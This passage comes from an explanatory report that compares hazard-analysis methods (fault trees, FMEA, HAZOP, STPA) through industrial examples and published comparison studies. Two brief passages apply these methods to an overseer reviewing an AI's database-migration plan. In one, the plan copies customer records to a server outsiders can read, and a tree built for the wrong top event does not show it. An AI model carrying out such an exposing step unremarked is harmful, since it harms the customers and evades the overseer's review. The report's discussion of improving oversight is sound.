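The valve's maintenance record would also give little warning, since the computer would account for only about one in eleven of its failures to close. The mistake also misdirects spending. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the total, and they recommend using the tree to decide where to spend. With D missing from the tree, a valve that fails half as often appears to cut the risk of a spill by 45%, when the actual reduction is less than 5%.

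Vesely and colleagues warn about a similar mistake in setting the boundary of an analysis. Suppose engineers consider only events with a probability of around 1 in 1,000 and protect against each with a backup, which brings the calculated probability down to 1 in a million. If they have ignored other events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the system is a hundred times less safe than they think. Vesely and colleagues say that careless analysts arrive at absurd figures such as 10⁻¹⁶ this way, which mean only that the system will fail in some way nobody considered.

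Thomas cites two accidents in which supposedly independent protections failed together. The Challenger shuttle's booster joints had primary and backup O-rings (rubber seals), and low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the losses of grid power and the backup diesel generators also had the same origin.

### Somebody has to name the top event

An analyst can build a fault tree only for an accident that somebody has already thought of. Thomas says that some other method must identify the accident, and Ericson lists as a common misconception the idea that a fault tree is a hazard analysis. Vesely and colleagues stress that a tree is "not a model of all possible system failures". It includes only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst considers credible.

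In the acid transfer, even a perfect tree for "acid spills from the reactor" would omit the chlorine hazard from leftover bleach, because chlorine can escape without any acid spilling. That hazard would need its own tree, with a top event such as "poisonous gas escapes", and someone would have to think of that event first.

This matters less where people agree on what counts as a disaster. Vesely and colleagues observe that engineers may disagree about whether an aircraft is a success but still agree that a crash is a failure. The Minuteman analysts drew only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a "fault launch". Vesely and colleagues say that careful analysis of these three covered the whole missile system. But the missile engineers already knew which events they feared, and engineers working on a new kind of system may not.

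Stamatelatos and colleagues say that even experienced analysts get the top event wrong "a surprising number of times", typically because they never checked the definition with the person who has to make the decision. For a crewed launch, the top event could be the loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and each would probably give a different tree. Vesely and colleagues add that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific makes it too narrow to be much use.

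An overseer questioning an AI presumably has the same problem. In the weekend database move, the overseer might choose "customer records are lost" as the top event, and an honest AI could help build a thorough tree beneath it. If the plan also copied the records to a server that outsiders can read, the tree wouldn't show this, because no record is lost. The overseer would have to name disclosure as a separate top event.

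### Pairs of failures, shared causes and both directions

Engineers have long known about these limits and have developed several ways round them. One is to extend FMEA to more than one failure at a time. In *A formalisation of failure mode analysis of control systems*, Taylor (1973) described tracing what follows "each failure, or each group of failures".

Vesely and colleagues show how to do this for pairs with a double failure matrix, which lists every failure mode along both the rows and the columns. Their example is a motor with two parallel fuel lines and two valves in each line. Each valve can stick open or closed, so there are 8 single failures, none of them serious. Of the 24 possible pairs involving different valves, four cut off the fuel and two make it impossible to shut off. The matrix also helped to compare designs by showing that adding a linking pipe with its own valve roughly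 halved the number of ways to lose the fuel.

Analysing combinations of failures is difficult because their number grows so fast. A system with 100 components and three failure modes each has 300 single failures, 44,550 pairs and over 4 million triples. At three minutes each, the single failures would take 15 hours to analyse and the pairs more than 2,200 hours. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that software can handle more combinations, but that analysts must still restrict which ones they consider. A fault tree avoids most of this work by including only the combinations that lead to one chosen accident.

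The matrix would have paired the stuck valve with the broken level switch, but it would not have shown that one frozen computer could cause both. Common-cause analysis looks for such shared causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend looking for minimal cut sets whose events are alike. If the system fails only when three identical valves fail, a single manufacturing defect may be enough. University of Bremen gives a software example, in which redundant components run the same program in step and so may fail at the same moment. This check would have identified Challenger's two O-rings, but it might well have missed the power grid and diesel generator at Fukushima because they are not alike.

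Fault hazard analysis, an extension of FMEA used on the Minuteman III programme, covers more of these cases. Its worksheet has one column for upstream components that could trigger the fault and another for conditions, such as heat, to which the component is sensitive. In the acid plant, "control computer" would be listed as upstream of both the valve and the level switch, and an analyst comparing the rows could spot the connection. The columns help only if the analyst traces the dependencies far enough. If the valve and the switch had separate computers on the same electrical circuit, an analyst who stopped at "computer" would miss the link.

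The analyst can also fall back on a crude method that Vesely and colleagues call the parts count, which is to assume that any single failure causes the whole system to fail and add up all the probabilities. This covers hidden dependencies between the listed components without anyone having to find them, but it is very pessimistic. For the acid plant it gives a probability of about 0.02, about 18 times the figure that includes the frozen computer.

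Using FMEA and fault trees together is probably the most useful of these remedies. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts generally need to work both backward, to focus on a particular accident, and forward, to make sure the analysis is broad enough. Analysts can take top events from the effects column of an FMEA, then use a fault tree to find which combinations of failures lead to them. In the acid plant, an analyst who reads the row in which only the level switch prevents a flood ought to name "acid spills from the reactor" as a top event. The tree for that event contains the pair of failures missing from the worksheet.

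Using the two methods together still wouldn't reveal the chlorine hazard. No component fails when bleach is left in a pipe, so the worksheet has no row for it and provides no top event for a tree. Once somebody had named the escape of gas as the top event, a tree could include the bleach, just as it could include a misleading procedure or a mistaken command, but neither method prompts the analyst to look for such causes.

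Naming the right top event doesn't guarantee a complete tree either. Thomas reproduces part of a fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system, in which an air traffic controller gives no instruction to two aircraft on conflicting paths. The tree covers the case where no alert appears and the case where the controller takes the alert for a false alarm, but not the case where the alert appears and the controller doesn't notice it. Thomas was arguing for STPA and had a reason to choose unflattering examples, but the tree does omit that case.

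## What does STPA ask that the older methods do not?

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA largely for hazards like the leftover bleach in the acid plant, where the parts work but the system still causes harm. Her premise is that accidents come from inadequate control as well as broken parts, so an STPA team examines commands rather than components.

### Control loops and the Moerdijk explosion

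Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) illustrates the premise with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and gas built up. The liquid in a separation vessel also rose too high, so an automatic device closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but trapped the gas. Although the protective devices worked as designed, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

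Leveson describes such a plant as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a manager, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its commands using a process model, its current picture of the process. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it is a set of stored values. The Moerdijk operators' mental model was wrong because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, partly for lack of a reading of how fast the temperature was rising, so they added heat. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst was safe with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests.

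STPA still treats broken parts as one of several reasons why control can be inadequate. Leveson analysed Moerdijk after the accident, when investigators had already explained the chemistry. An STPA team working beforehand might well have shared the belief that the catalyst was harmless, and would have needed some reason to doubt it.

### From losses to unsafe commands

*An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial by Leveson and John Thomas, uses the example of a controller for the doors of a subway train. The four steps go roughly like this:

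1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss here is death or injury to a passenger. The hazards are that the doors close on someone in the doorway, that they open when the train is moving or not in a station, and that people cannot get out in an emergency.
2. Draw the control structure, which is a diagram of the controllers, their commands and their feedback. The door controller has four commands: open the doors, stop opening them, close them, and stop closing them. It needs to know whether the train is moving, whether it is in line with a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether the doorway is clear.
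3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning the circumstances in which each command would lead to one of the hazards.
4. Identify the loss scenarios, which explain how each of these could come about.

The diagram can be useful by itself. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) applied STPA to a cooling system at a Finnish nuclear power station. The nuclear experts he consulted thought the diagram was the most useful part of the method, because it combined information from many documents and gave people from different disciplines something to discuss.

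In the third step, the team has to consider the circumstances because a command is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. Opening the doors is necessary at a platform and dangerous between stations. The team considers four ways in which the command could be unsafe:

| Way of being unsafe | "Open doors" |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The train has stopped and people need to evacuate, or the doors have closed on someone at a platform |
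| Given when dangerous | The train is moving, or it has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | People need to evacuate, and the command comes too long after the train has stopped |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The signal ends while the doors are only partly open, and people cannot get out |

The last row applies to doors that move only while the signal lasts. In the tutorial's design, the doors keep moving until another command arrives, so "open doors" has no duration, and the team examines "stop opening" as a separate command.

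Thomas recommends listing every combination of circumstances so that the team doesn't overlook one. The controller tracks four variables with two possible values each, which gives 16 contexts in which it might fail to open the doors. Keeping the doors shut while the train is moving causes none of the three hazards, so eight of the contexts share a single row, and the full table needs only six rows. The values have to cover every possibility. "Open" and "closed", for example, leave out a door that is partly open.

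Filling in the table can also expose conflicts. If a moving train catches fire, opening the doors endangers the passengers, and so does keeping the doors shut. No rule for the door controller resolves this. Thomas suggests letting passengers walk through to the next carriage and having the brakes stop the train, both of which are outside the system the team set out to analyse.

STPA differs from the older methods more in its diagram and its fourth step than in its four prompts. The diagram includes the people and managers as well as the machinery, and in the fourth step the team examines what each controller takes to be true. The prompts are not very new, since Pumfrey's SHARD already covered omission, commission, and early and late messages.

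### When every part works as specified

In the fourth step, the team works out why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not have the intended effect. In Koivisto's example of the latter, an operator at the nuclear plant correctly connects the water supply to a pump, but there is air in the pipe. During a severe accident nobody can reach the valve that would let the air out, and the pump destroys itself.

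An unsafe command often comes from a wrong process model. In another exercise in *An STPA Primer*, software controls a chemical reactor in which cooling water must be flowing before the catalyst is added. The software might treat the water valve as open because it sent the command to open it. Even a confirmation from the valve may mean only that the command arrived. The primer suggests measuring whether water is flowing through the pipe.

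The train doors can show how this leads to an accident without any failure. Suppose that the designers have specified the following:

- The speed sensor reports anything below 2 kilometres an hour as zero, because it cannot measure such low speeds.
- The software may open the doors when the reported speed is zero and the train is in line with the platform.
- The driver may creep forward after arriving, to line the train up more exactly.

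A driver moves a train forward at 1 kilometre an hour. The sensor reports zero, the software opens the doors, and a passenger steps off the moving train and falls. The sensor and software have worked as specified, and the driver has followed instructions. The error is that the sensor's designers used "zero" to mean "below 2 kilometres an hour", while the software's writers took it to mean "stopped".

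An FMEA would list ways the sensor could fail, but the sensor hasn't failed. An STPA team would ask how the software could record the train as stopped while it is moving, which leads fairly directly to the definition of zero. A SHARD team could also find the problem by considering a wrong value for the speed, provided it didn't assume that a wrong value must come from a broken sensor. One remedy is to let the doors open only when the brakes are on. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to stop tracing causes once they have found an effective remedy, so the STPA team wouldn't need to list every other reason for a false reading of zero.

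Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, describe a similar mismatch in a reactor whose software shuts it down whenever the pressure passes a limit. The operators expect the pressure to pass that limit during start-up and consider this acceptable, but the software shuts the reactor down every time they try to start it.

An overseer could probably ask an AI the same kind of question about its plan. Before approving a step that deletes the old database, the overseer could ask what must be true for the deletion to be safe and how the AI will check that.

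### The claim that STPA finds everything the others find

Leveson wrote in the 2013 tutorial that the causes STPA identifies are "a superset of those identified by other techniques".

This could mean that STPA has a place for every kind of cause, which is nearly true by construction. A stuck valve, for instance, is a reason why a correct command has no effect. It could also mean that a team using STPA will in practice write down everything that a team using FMEA or HAZOP would have found. That depends on what people notice in the time they have, and only comparisons can test it.

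Leveson reported that STPA had outperformed the traditional methods in every real-world comparison, and gave these examples:

- Missile defence. In 2003, two people spent three months applying STPA to the new US missile defence system, looking for ways in which it might launch by accident. The system had already been through the standard analyses. They found so many flaws, including missing cases in the software requirements and subtle timing errors, that the system's deployment was delayed for six months.
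- A Japanese spacecraft. The Japanese space agency JAXA tried STPA on the HTV, an unmanned craft that carries cargo to the International Space Station. STPA found everything in the fault tree analysis that NASA required. It also found further scenarios, mostly involving design flaws and software, and some in which the astronauts, the craft and the two ground control teams interacted dangerously.
- An air traffic procedure. An MIT project found all the causes in the official analysis, which had used fault trees and event trees, and many more.
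- A blood gas analyser. A team had spent a year on an FMEA of this medical device and found 75 hazardous scenarios, but not the one that led to its recall. One person using STPA for two weeks found 175, of which nine led to the behaviour behind the recall.
- A nuclear power plant design. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, had experts apply several methods to the same design, including fault trees, HAZOP, FMEA and STPA. An accident had occurred at a plant of that design, and the analysts didn't know about it. Only STPA found the scenario.

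The missile defence and blood gas studies have a similar weakness. Both applied STPA after another analysis, and a second search by any method is likely to find something new. The blood gas study also used a device whose FMEA had already missed something serious, so on that point STPA could only equal the FMEA or do better.

EPRI's trial was much fairer, because experts applied each method to the same design without knowing about the accident. It is probably the best evidence on Leveson's list, but it covers only one accident. Leveson co-authored the spacecraft and air traffic papers, and the blood gas study was a master's thesis at MIT, where she works. Most of the list comes from people with a stake in the method, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

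### The US nuclear regulator's trial

Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, report a trial of STPA with 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Thomas led the study, and three NRC staff collaborated on the report. After attending seminars, the participants worked in groups of two to eight on two real systems from the nuclear industry. Both systems had flaws that the original teams had missed and that had led to actual events, but nobody told the participants this until they had submitted their results. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results.

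The trial gives good evidence that engineers can learn the basics of STPA fairly quickly. It is much weaker as a comparison with the older methods, because no parallel group looked for the flaws using HAZOP or FMEA. Sixty engineers taking a fresh look might have found some of them with any method. The trial again used systems whose original analysis had failed, and participants could consult an STPA expert while they worked.

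The staff thought STPA would complement the regulator's existing work, but they didn't know how much the quality of an analysis depends on who does it. The regulator also had no criteria for judging whether an analyst was competent or a submitted analysis was adequate. Thomas and colleagues mention that the founders of STPA have set up an organisation to certify people in it, which gives the founders a further interest in its success.

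### Two comparisons by other researchers

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had not seen those results, analysed it with FMEA using the same documents.

FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. By the researchers' count, 13 were common to both, 9 came only from STPA and 8 came only from FMEA, so STPA did not find everything that FMEA did. FMEA also did better on software than STPA's supporters would predict, since 62% of the hazards only it found involved software errors. However, STPA gave more detailed causes and was the only method with unique findings about interactions between components.

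Each method had only one analyst, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. A more experienced STPA team might have found the missing eight. But if every hazard that STPA misses is blamed on poor execution, no comparison could ever count against the superset claim.

Koivisto's result fits the claim better. He studied the backup cooling system for a spent fuel pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The existing risk model contained 40 failure modes for 27 components, taken from an FMEA, and four operator errors, taken from a separate human reliability analysis. The STPA analysis identified all 40 failure modes, as well as scenarios similar to the four operator errors.

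STPA also described the human errors more fully. The existing model had a single probability that the operator would fail to notice the system was needed or fail to operate it. With STPA, Koivisto could distinguish an operator who cannot reach the valves because of flooding or radiation from one who connects the pump to an empty tank because the instructions are wrong.

He still concluded that the benefits were too small to justify using STPA in the plant's risk assessment. He thought FMEA was probably more efficient for single broken components, and the STPA handbook warns that concentrating on them reduces the method to an FMEA. A team that wants STPA to cover everything FMEA covers may therefore have to do much of the FMEA's work.

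Fortum, the plant's operator, suggested the topic and paid for the research, which began as a master's thesis. The company had an interest in the cost of its risk assessments, but no obvious reason to want STPA to fail. A more important limitation is that the system is simple and manually operated. Koivisto acknowledges that STPA might show more of its strengths on a complex system, and expects it to become more useful as nuclear plants rely more on software.

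### Combining STPA with fault trees

EPRI also sponsored research into which methods could deal with digital equipment in nuclear plants, including the threat of cyber-attacks. *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, by Williams and Clark, reports that this research concluded that no single method in its current form could address all the hazards. STPA was good at finding new ways for digital equipment to cause harm, and fault trees were good at showing which combinations mattered.

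This doesn't directly contradict the superset claim, which is only about finding hazards. The researchers also wanted a method to evaluate and rank them, and STPA has no built-in way to do that. This is a reason not to use STPA alone, at least for anyone who can't fix everything.

Sandia National Laboratories, the US government research centre where Williams and Clark work, developed a method called HAZCADS, in which analysts use STPA to identify unsafe commands and then add them to an ordinary fault tree as possible causes. Williams and Clark tried it on a small laboratory rig in which a pump and a valve keep water in a cooling tank. The ordinary fault tree for the tank draining had 7 basic events, and the combined tree had 30.

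In the ordinary fault tree, draining the tank took two separate failures. The combined tree added the missing events that STPA had identified, and showed that one operator's workstation or one network switch could drain the tank alone by sending the wrong commands to both the pump and the valve. Each was a shared cause, like the frozen computer in the acid plant.

The method can also show where not to spend money. In a second example, a fictional system that supplies water to a nuclear plant's steam generators, 8 of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the combinations that would stop the supply. A security team worried only about that outcome could concentrate on the other ten. Both examples come from the combined method's developers, and neither tests it against a real accident.

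### Leveson's restatement in 2026

Leveson now presents her approach as an extension of the older assumptions about accidents. She calls HAZOP "a very powerful hazard analysis method", but argues that computers, greater complexity and the changed role of operators have made it less adequate. She admits that very few scientific studies have compared HAZOP and STPA. She considers many of the published comparisons unfair because they compare expert HAZOP teams with people new to STPA and use very simple systems.

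The comparison she considers best involved a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team analysed the system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions, but did not identify the need to shut off a gas supply valve when another part of the plant tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before it happened. This team had less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team had, and was less familiar with the plant. Only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the changes the plant later made.

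The result is impressive, particularly as the STPA team had fewer resources. But it has the same problem as the blood gas study, because the researchers chose the plant after the HAZOP had missed the hazard. A balanced test would also include plants where HAZOP had caught a serious hazard, to see whether STPA did too. Thomas appears to have co-written the study, so it may not be independent either.

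Leveson's claim that none of the attempts to extend the traditional methods to software have succeeded in practice also looks too strong. SHARD had some success in Pumfrey's Airbus trial, and Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA found many software hazards, though both studies were small.

Another disagreement is about probability. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce safe behaviour, not by how likely failures are. Koivisto replies to this kind of criticism that the exact frequency of an accident often isn't the main point of a risk assessment. The calculation shows which components contribute most to the risk, which the owner of an old plant with a limited budget needs to know. STPA gave Koivisto many scenarios even for a simple system, but didn't show which to deal with first.

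Leveson herself wants more comparisons, including of costs and of trained analysts' performance. She adds that the process industry needs better tools even if her approach turns out not to be the answer.

### Why a longer list may not mean fewer accidents

Most of these studies count findings, and the count depends partly on how the analyst divides them up. Koivisto noticed that his total changed greatly depending on how readily he merged similar causes into one scenario. In the car study, Sulaman and colleagues' diagram shows 9 hazards that only STPA found, but their item-by-item list shows 11 STPA hazards with no FMEA match. The figures differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.

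Combinations inflate the count further. In the steam generator example, the ordinary fault tree gave 36 combinations of failures and the combined tree gave 256. Having about seven times as many combinations doesn't make the plant seven times as dangerous, because each new unsafe command can pair with many existing failures, and one good safeguard might remove dozens of combinations at once.

A method that produces a longer list can also be worse at separating real hazards from false alarms. Suppose that 60 of the 75 scenarios in the blood gas FMEA were real hazards, as were 70 of the 175 from STPA (the 60 and 70 are invented). STPA would then have found 10 more real hazards and raised 90 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the 10 hazards are and how long it takes to dismiss the 90 false alarms.

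Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. The missile defence study gives the clearest evidence of this happening, because the newly found flaws delayed the system's deployment until engineers had fixed them. But nobody knows whether any of those flaws would have caused a missile launch. None of the studies compared the number of accidents at similar plants that had used different methods.

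## How much do these methods miss when they are measured?

To find out what a method misses, researchers need a second list of hazards to check the first one against. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, thought that critics who called safety analyses incomplete had little basis for saying so, because hardly anyone had evaluated the methods scientifically. He proposed three measures, each with a different second list:

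- Validity compares the analysis with real accidents. If accident reports name 20 hazards and the team had listed 14 of them, validity is 70%.
- Coverage compares it with other methods. If several methods together find 50 hazards of the kind HAZOP looks for, and HAZOP found 40 of them, its coverage is 80%.
- Reliability compares teams using the same method. If two teams list 50 different hazards between them and one team listed 45, that team's reliability is 90%.

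None of these measures completeness in Taylor's sense, which is the share of all real hazards that an analysis finds. Coverage and reliability count only hazards that some analyst wrote down, and validity counts only those that have already caused trouble. Rushton and colleagues point out that about 15 years of satisfactory operation would not show that a plant's automatic shutdown devices are good enough. A fault that causes an accident once in 1,000 years on average has about a 98.5% chance of causing none in 15 years.

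Suokas had already tried all three comparisons in his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. He tested HAZOP and work safety analysis, which examines the tasks in a job. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, give his figures for HAZOP as 89% for coverage and 71% for validity. Reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when he also counted the events leading up to accidents and the permanent weaknesses behind them. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

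Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the way analysts search, which he described as heuristic rather than algorithmic. A heuristic guides the search but, unlike an algorithm, can give different results depending on who uses it. HAZOP is a mixture of the two, since the guide words give every team the same deviations but the causes depend on what its members think of. Two teams can therefore work through the same questions and still list different hazards. Suokas had limited time and resources, and he asked readers to treat his results only as a basis for further research.

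### Sixty-nine incidents and four methods

*Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) is the broadest comparison of these methods with accidents. Suokas and Pyy collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants, and added 18 from an accident databank called FACTS. They considered HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis and MORT (management oversight and risk tree), which uses a standard diagram of possible management failings.

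Suokas and Pyy used the descriptions to identify what had contributed to each incident. They then decided which of these contributors the methods would have identified if someone had applied them to the whole plant. Their results were:

| Type of contributor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 0.66 |
| Human | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All | 0.55 |

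The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process, which was the Moerdijk operators' mistake. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management and information mostly in general terms. For example, an analysis might warn that instructions could be out of date without identifying the one that later misled someone.

These figures are judgements about analyses that nobody carried out. The researchers made them knowing how each incident had happened, which can make a method look better than it is. A real team might have said "reverse flow", failed to think of a cause and gone on to the next deviation, even though it seems obvious that REVERSE would have revealed the problem once you know that liquid ran backwards through a pipe. The study also can't show how much the results would vary between teams.

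There is also a bias in the other direction, because hazards that engineers find and remove don't usually cause accidents. Accident records therefore contain a disproportionate number of hazards that are hard to find. Suppose a team finds 90 of a plant's 100 hazards, and engineers eliminate those 90. Every later accident will come from the other ten, so a researcher who compares the team's list with the accident reports will calculate a validity of zero. Suokas and Pyy partly avoided this problem by judging what the methods would find rather than what earlier teams had found. However, design codes and ordinary reviews had probably already removed many of the hazards that were easier to find from the seven plants.

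The 0.55 also refers to contributors, not accidents, and an accident can have several contributors, so it does not follow that the methods would have failed to prevent 45% of the accidents. If an accident has three contributors and a team has a 55% chance of finding each one independently, it has a 91% chance of finding at least one, but only a 17% chance of finding all three. Finding one may be enough if removing it would break the chain of events, but it may not be if the team regards that contributor as harmless by itself, as in the FMEA rows for the acid valve and the level switch.

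Suokas and Pyy recommended analysing important human activities in more detail, developing new methods for problems in diagnosing the state of the process, and having plants systematically collect operating experience to supplement design-stage analysis. These recommendations depend more on the order of the three categories than on the exact figures, and the order seems more trustworthy. Hindsight would have to favour physical contributors very strongly to produce a gap as large as that between 0.66 and 0.33.

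### Where does the claim about "half" come from?

*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies done after an incident commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. Its abstract doesn't name the studies. The 0.55 from Suokas and Pyy is close, but it is a share of contributors rather than scenarios, and it concerns hypothetical analyses.

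A year earlier, in the thesis *Data-Based Semi-Automatic Hazard Identification for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios* (2017), Park had relied on a review of US accident investigations in which hazard analysis was an issue in 21 cases. Nobody had done an analysis in nine of them. In the other twelve (57%), the analysis had overlooked past experience or a credible scenario. This figure is also near half, but it is a share of accidents. It does not measure how many scenarios the twelve analyses had identified, and it leaves out plants where a good analysis had prevented an accident.

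A third figure near half comes from comparing HAZOP with another method. MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, used HAZOP studies of three oil and gas facilities and re-examined the same drawings with Process Flow Failure Modes, or PFFM. In PFFM, the analyst follows the flow through the plant and writes down possible equipment failures and operator errors before the team meets. MacGregor did not open the HAZOP worksheets while preparing the new ones. The totals, including some duplicates, were:

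| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM | HAZOP as a share of PFFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 62 | 93 | 67% |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 | 61% |
| Delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil | 688 | 1,470 | 47% |
| All three | 822 | 1,682 | 49% |

Some omissions were serious. For instance, two of the HAZOPs did not consider fire at all. The teams had considered individual pumps and valves failing, but not always the loss of electricity or compressed air that would make several fail at once. At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP listed almost as many causes as PFFM for the first part of the plant but only a fifth as many for the last. MacGregor suspected the team was tired or short of time, though the gas well study didn't show the same decline.

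But PFFM also missed some causes, so the 49% shouldn't be read as the share of all causes that HAZOP found. At the coking unit, 95 of the HAZOP causes had no match on the PFFM list. At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team raised five causes that depended on details such as maintenance and equipment location, which MacGregor could not have learned from the drawings. The first two facilities had no PFFM meeting where operators could have added such causes. MacGregor also runs an engineering firm and promotes PFFM, and nobody without a stake in the method repeated the comparison.

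MacGregor then estimates how many serious hazards one HAZOP facilitator misses each year. He starts with the 6,379 causes in one year's studies and assumes that another 51% of that number were missed. He estimates that 10% of the missed causes could lead to a leak and that 10% of those leaks lack adequate safeguards, which gives about 32. The two 10% figures are guesses, and if both were 3% the answer would be about 3. The 32 are also missed causes, several of which may lead to the same leak.

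Most of these comparisons don't measure how well a method separates real hazards from false ones. MacGregor argues that PFFM's extra recommendations were useful, but doesn't report how many of its 1,682 causes were real threats. In *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, Pasman and Rogers say that people who checked the output of HAZID, a computer program that automates HAZOP, judged only about 10% to 30% of its scenarios correct and useful. Developers of other programs claimed much better results, but nobody had organised a trial of them all on the same plant.

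### What can two teams tell us?

If two teams analyse the same system independently, the overlap between their lists can give an estimate of how many hazards both missed. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, says it has tried this at several sites with different but equally expert teams. It reports that their findings overlapped by 80%, and that each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios found by the other. The consultancy does not say how many sites or scenarios it compared, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its HAZOPs work well.

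Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, tag them and release them, then see how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. Caseley and colleagues apply the method to hazards:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both

Suppose teams A and B each find 100 major scenarios, and 95 are on both lists. B has therefore found 95% of A's scenarios. If B is equally good at finding the scenarios that A missed, B's 100 scenarios are also 95% of the total, so the total is 100 × 100 ÷ 95, or about 105. The teams have found 105 different scenarios between them (95 shared and 5 more from each), so on this estimate they have missed almost none.

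### Two defence contractors

Caseley and colleagues tested the estimate on a real project in which the UK Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to develop competing designs for equipment on a mobile land platform. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours in total on three early safety tasks, and the other spent 350.

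One auditor compared the contractors' hazard logs halfway through the assessment, and a second auditor compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46.9 |

The halfway figures leave out some optional extras that the customer later dropped. By the end, each contractor had found an estimated 85% to 88% of the hazards. Caseley and colleagues found this encouraging and thought the improvement might have come from the process maturing. Both contractors still missed fairly obvious hazards. One had not listed inadequate ventilation, and the other had not listed exposure to excessive vibration.

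The halfway results make the final estimate look less secure. The two logs already contained 56 different hazards by then, more than the final estimate's total of 47. Some hazards may have disappeared as the designs changed. The contractors may also have merged entries, or the second auditor may have matched them more generously. Matching often required judgement. For example, one contractor had separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the other wrote only "human error". Counting this as one match or three would change the estimate.

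Even when both contractors identified a hazard, they sometimes disagreed about its severity. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. In two cases, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most of the differences, such as one design containing more toxic materials.

### Two hospital teams

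FMEA teams agreed much less in a British hospital trust, where two groups of staff from different hospitals separately examined the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both groups divided the process into similar steps, from starting the drug to stopping it. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. They also scored the failures very differently, so they would have dealt with them in a different order.

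The two-team formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 possible failures. If that is right, each group found about a third of them, and together they found 83, or 56%. Some of the disagreement might come from real differences between the hospitals. The groups may also have described similar failures in different words, which would make the estimate too high.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) also checked the results against real incidents. Three years of the trust's incident reports included 22 within the scope of the FMEAs. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of these (59%). Of the other nine, two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route and seven involved omitted doses. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they were the most commonly reported problem.

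A HAZOP team would probably have considered omitted doses, because applying the guide word NO to "give the dose" means asking what happens if the dose is not given. FMEA has no such prompt. But 22 is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 22 runs from about 39% to 77%.

Incident reports are also a poor record of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which reporting systems picked up about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reviewing patients' records, and another in which staff reports revealed only 1% of prescribing errors. Omitted doses could be prominent in incident reports partly because they are easy to notice and report. Shebl and colleagues had also asked 56 other health professionals to review the teams' work, but only three replied. One pointed out that the teams had missed failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's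 weight and age.

### The hazards that neither team can see

In the earlier example, two teams each found 100 scenarios and shared 95. If the plant has another 40 hazards that neither team can see, perhaps because they arise only during maintenance and both teams examined only normal operation, the true total is 145. Each team has then found 69% of the hazards, and together they have found 72%. The formula still gives a total of 105, because it uses only the two lists and their overlap, which have not changed.

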